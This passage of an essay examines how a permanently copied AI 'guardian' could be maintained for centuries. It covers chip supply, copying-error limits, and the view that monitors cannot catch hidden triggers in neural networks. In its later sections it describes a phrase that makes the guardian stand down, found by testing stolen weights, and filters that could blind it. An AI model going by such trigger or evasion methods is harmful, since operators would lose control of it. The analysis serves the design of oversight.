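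The operators can discard machines only while someone makes new ones. RCA, which made Voyager's memory chip, no longer exists, and EEJournal's writer couldn't find a finished chip of that type for sale. The guardian has seven replicas with 16 processors each, so it needs 112 new processors every five years, or about 22 a year. No modern chip plant could stay in business on that order alone, so the guardian depends on a civilisation that wants chips for other reasons.

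A chip plant in turn needs electricity, very pure chemicals, and precise machines from other factories. Spare processors could cover an interruption of a few decades, though they age even in storage. A small plant for simpler chips would be easier to maintain, but the guardian would run more slowly on them. If everything failed, the weights could survive in glass and a later generation could restart the guardian, but it would protect nobody until then.

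A civilisation might eventually automate all this with factories that build other factories, but then errors could build up from one generation to the next. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay about self-replicating spacecraft, applies a limit that the chemist Manfred Eigen found in 1971. Suppose a machine's instructions have ν units, and copying gets each one wrong with probability μ. The chance of a perfect copy is then about e^(−μν). If sound machines produce s times as many copies as defective ones, the sound type survives only if s × e^(−μν) is greater than 1, which gives

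μ < ln s / ν

With s = 2, the error rate for the guardian's 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights must be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit. Living cells make about one error per billion to ten billion DNA bases, even after repair.

The limit applies when each machine copies its parent and nothing else checks the result, so factories can avoid it by checking their digital instructions against a master copy.

Physical errors are harder to correct, because a length or a chemical's purity can drift by any amount. If each factory copied its ruler from the one before and made it one part in a million too long, the ruler would be 0.2% too long after 2,000 copies. Across a 30-centimetre silicon wafer, that is an error of 0.6 millimetres, thousands of times the size of a transistor. The essay's remedy is to calibrate against something that doesn't change. The metre, for example, is defined by the speed of light,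 so any factory can measure it without copying an older ruler.

The equipment that corrects errors can also fail, and so can whatever corrects that equipment. According to the essay, this chain can end if each level removes errors faster than it adds them, as in von Neumann's circuits. This is convincing for digital instructions but much less certain for whole factories, since nobody has built one that can make all its own parts.

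### Ellen and Landry's objection

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on arguments by Forrest Landry, argues that error correction cannot keep an advanced AI safe. When someone proposed giving an AI enough error-correcting codes to stay intact until the end of the universe, Ellen replied that the proposal attributed "a magical quality" to the codes.

Ellen argues that each level of a system has its own kinds of error. What counts as an error is less clear at higher levels. Spare copies can repair a flipped bit, checksums can find a damaged message, and antivirus programs can recognise some malicious software, but none of these methods detects a hidden trigger in a neural network.

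Ellen also argues that monitoring all the physical effects of a piece of code takes more code than the piece itself, and the extra code has effects of its own. Harm may spread before a monitor detects it. Variants whose side effects happen to help them persist will then become more common, and the machinery will gradually change the world toward the conditions it needs to persist, which differ from those humans need. A checker that could prevent this would have to stay perfectly accurate for millennia, and would need another checker to check it.

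Ellen and Landry are mainly concerned with self-sufficient machines that keep learning and changing their own code. The best reply for a guardian is that selection requires changes to pass from one generation to the next. If a fault helps one machine stay in service longer, its successor still gets its weights and programs from the master copy, so the fault isn't passed on.

The operators also don't have to trace every side effect. They can restore a flipped bit without knowing what flipped it, and the reference specification defines what counts as an error in the whole network's calculation as well as in stored bits. The checks can be imperfect, because the operators can take one replica offline and inspect it while six continue to work, and they can repeat the checks on separate equipment.

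The objection is much stronger for the parts that have no master copy. No code can determine whether the guardian's judgement is wise or whether a new adapter describes the world fairly. Selection could also affect the guardian's surroundings, for example if manufacturers kept the processor designs that sell best and dropped those that are easiest to check. Ellen and Landry seem right that error correction doesn't control the guardian's effects on the world, but this doesn't mean the guardian's own computation has to change.

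### A flaw found after a thousand years

Suppose in year 1,000 someone discovers that a certain phrase in an intercepted message makes the guardian stand down. The operators can patch the flaw, which changes the agent, or leave it, which lets any enemy who knows the phrase switch the guardian off.

Exact copying makes the second choice especially dangerous. An attacker who steals a copy of the weights can test millions of messages on it in private. The real guardian will respond just as the stolen copy did if its memory and the rest of its input are the same. A message that works on one replica will also work on the other six. Frequent changes to ordinary software spoil some attacks, but attackers might have centuries to prepare for a guardian that stays the same.

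Even careful planning can't prevent such flaws. Castro and Liskov's 2000 system relied on a hash function called MD5, for which researchers found a collision in 2004. If someone had built MD5 into permanent circuits, its protection would have lasted four years.

Some flaws are easy to repair without changing the agent. If a program departs from the reference specification, a patch only makes the agent do what its makers specified. The dilemma arises when the flaw is in the specification or the weights, because repairing it changes the agent.

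Patching the weights is risky because it changes the master copy, so comparing machines with the master can no longer reveal a mistake in the patch. If the operators made one patch a century and each had a 1% chance of doing unnoticed harm, the chance that none of the first 100 did any would be about 37%. It would be safer to leave the weights alone and add a filter that removes the dangerous phrase before it reaches the network. Each filter would be a separate file that later operators could test against the original guardian or withdraw. But an attacker might find another wording that gets through, and the filter could also remove the phrase from an honest report.

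### Who guards the maintenance layer

This suggests dividing the system into an unchangeable core and a maintenance layer that operators can change. The core would contain the weights, instructions and reference specification. The maintenance layer would contain filters, sensor adapters, cryptography and programs for particular machines.

Castro and Liskov built something similar on a small scale. A timer regularly interrupts each replica and starts a recovery program from read-only memory, which nobody can alter without physical access to the machine. Earlier designs assumed that replicas ran everything from such memory.

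The layer solves the patching problem but moves much of the power to the people who control it. A filter that removed every report about one country's army would leave the core intact but make the guardian useless against that army. The guardian could review changes to the layer, but it would learn about them through the layer, which could hide them.

The operators could apply the logic of replication to people by giving each of the seven replicas its own site and staff, and requiring five sites to approve any change. If each site independently had a 5% chance of approving a corrupt change, five or more would do so about six times in a million. Over 2,000 corrupt proposals, the chance that at least one would be approved is about 1%. But if one government controlled all seven sites, the vote would give no protection. The rule also lets any three sites block a necessary repair.

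The core could contain a few fixed rules about the layer. These rules might forbid the layer from altering the weights or reducing the number of voting replicas, and require a public record of every change. Before approving a filter, the sites would replay old inputs with and without it and investigate every decision that differed.

A one-year waiting period would give people time to find mistakes, but it would leave urgent flaws unfixed in the meantime. The rules could therefore allow an emergency change that takes effect as soon as three sites approve it and expires after 30 days unless two more sites approve it. Corrupt staff at three sites could still blind the guardian for 30 days, so the makers would have to decide whether that is less dangerous than leaving a known flaw unfixed.
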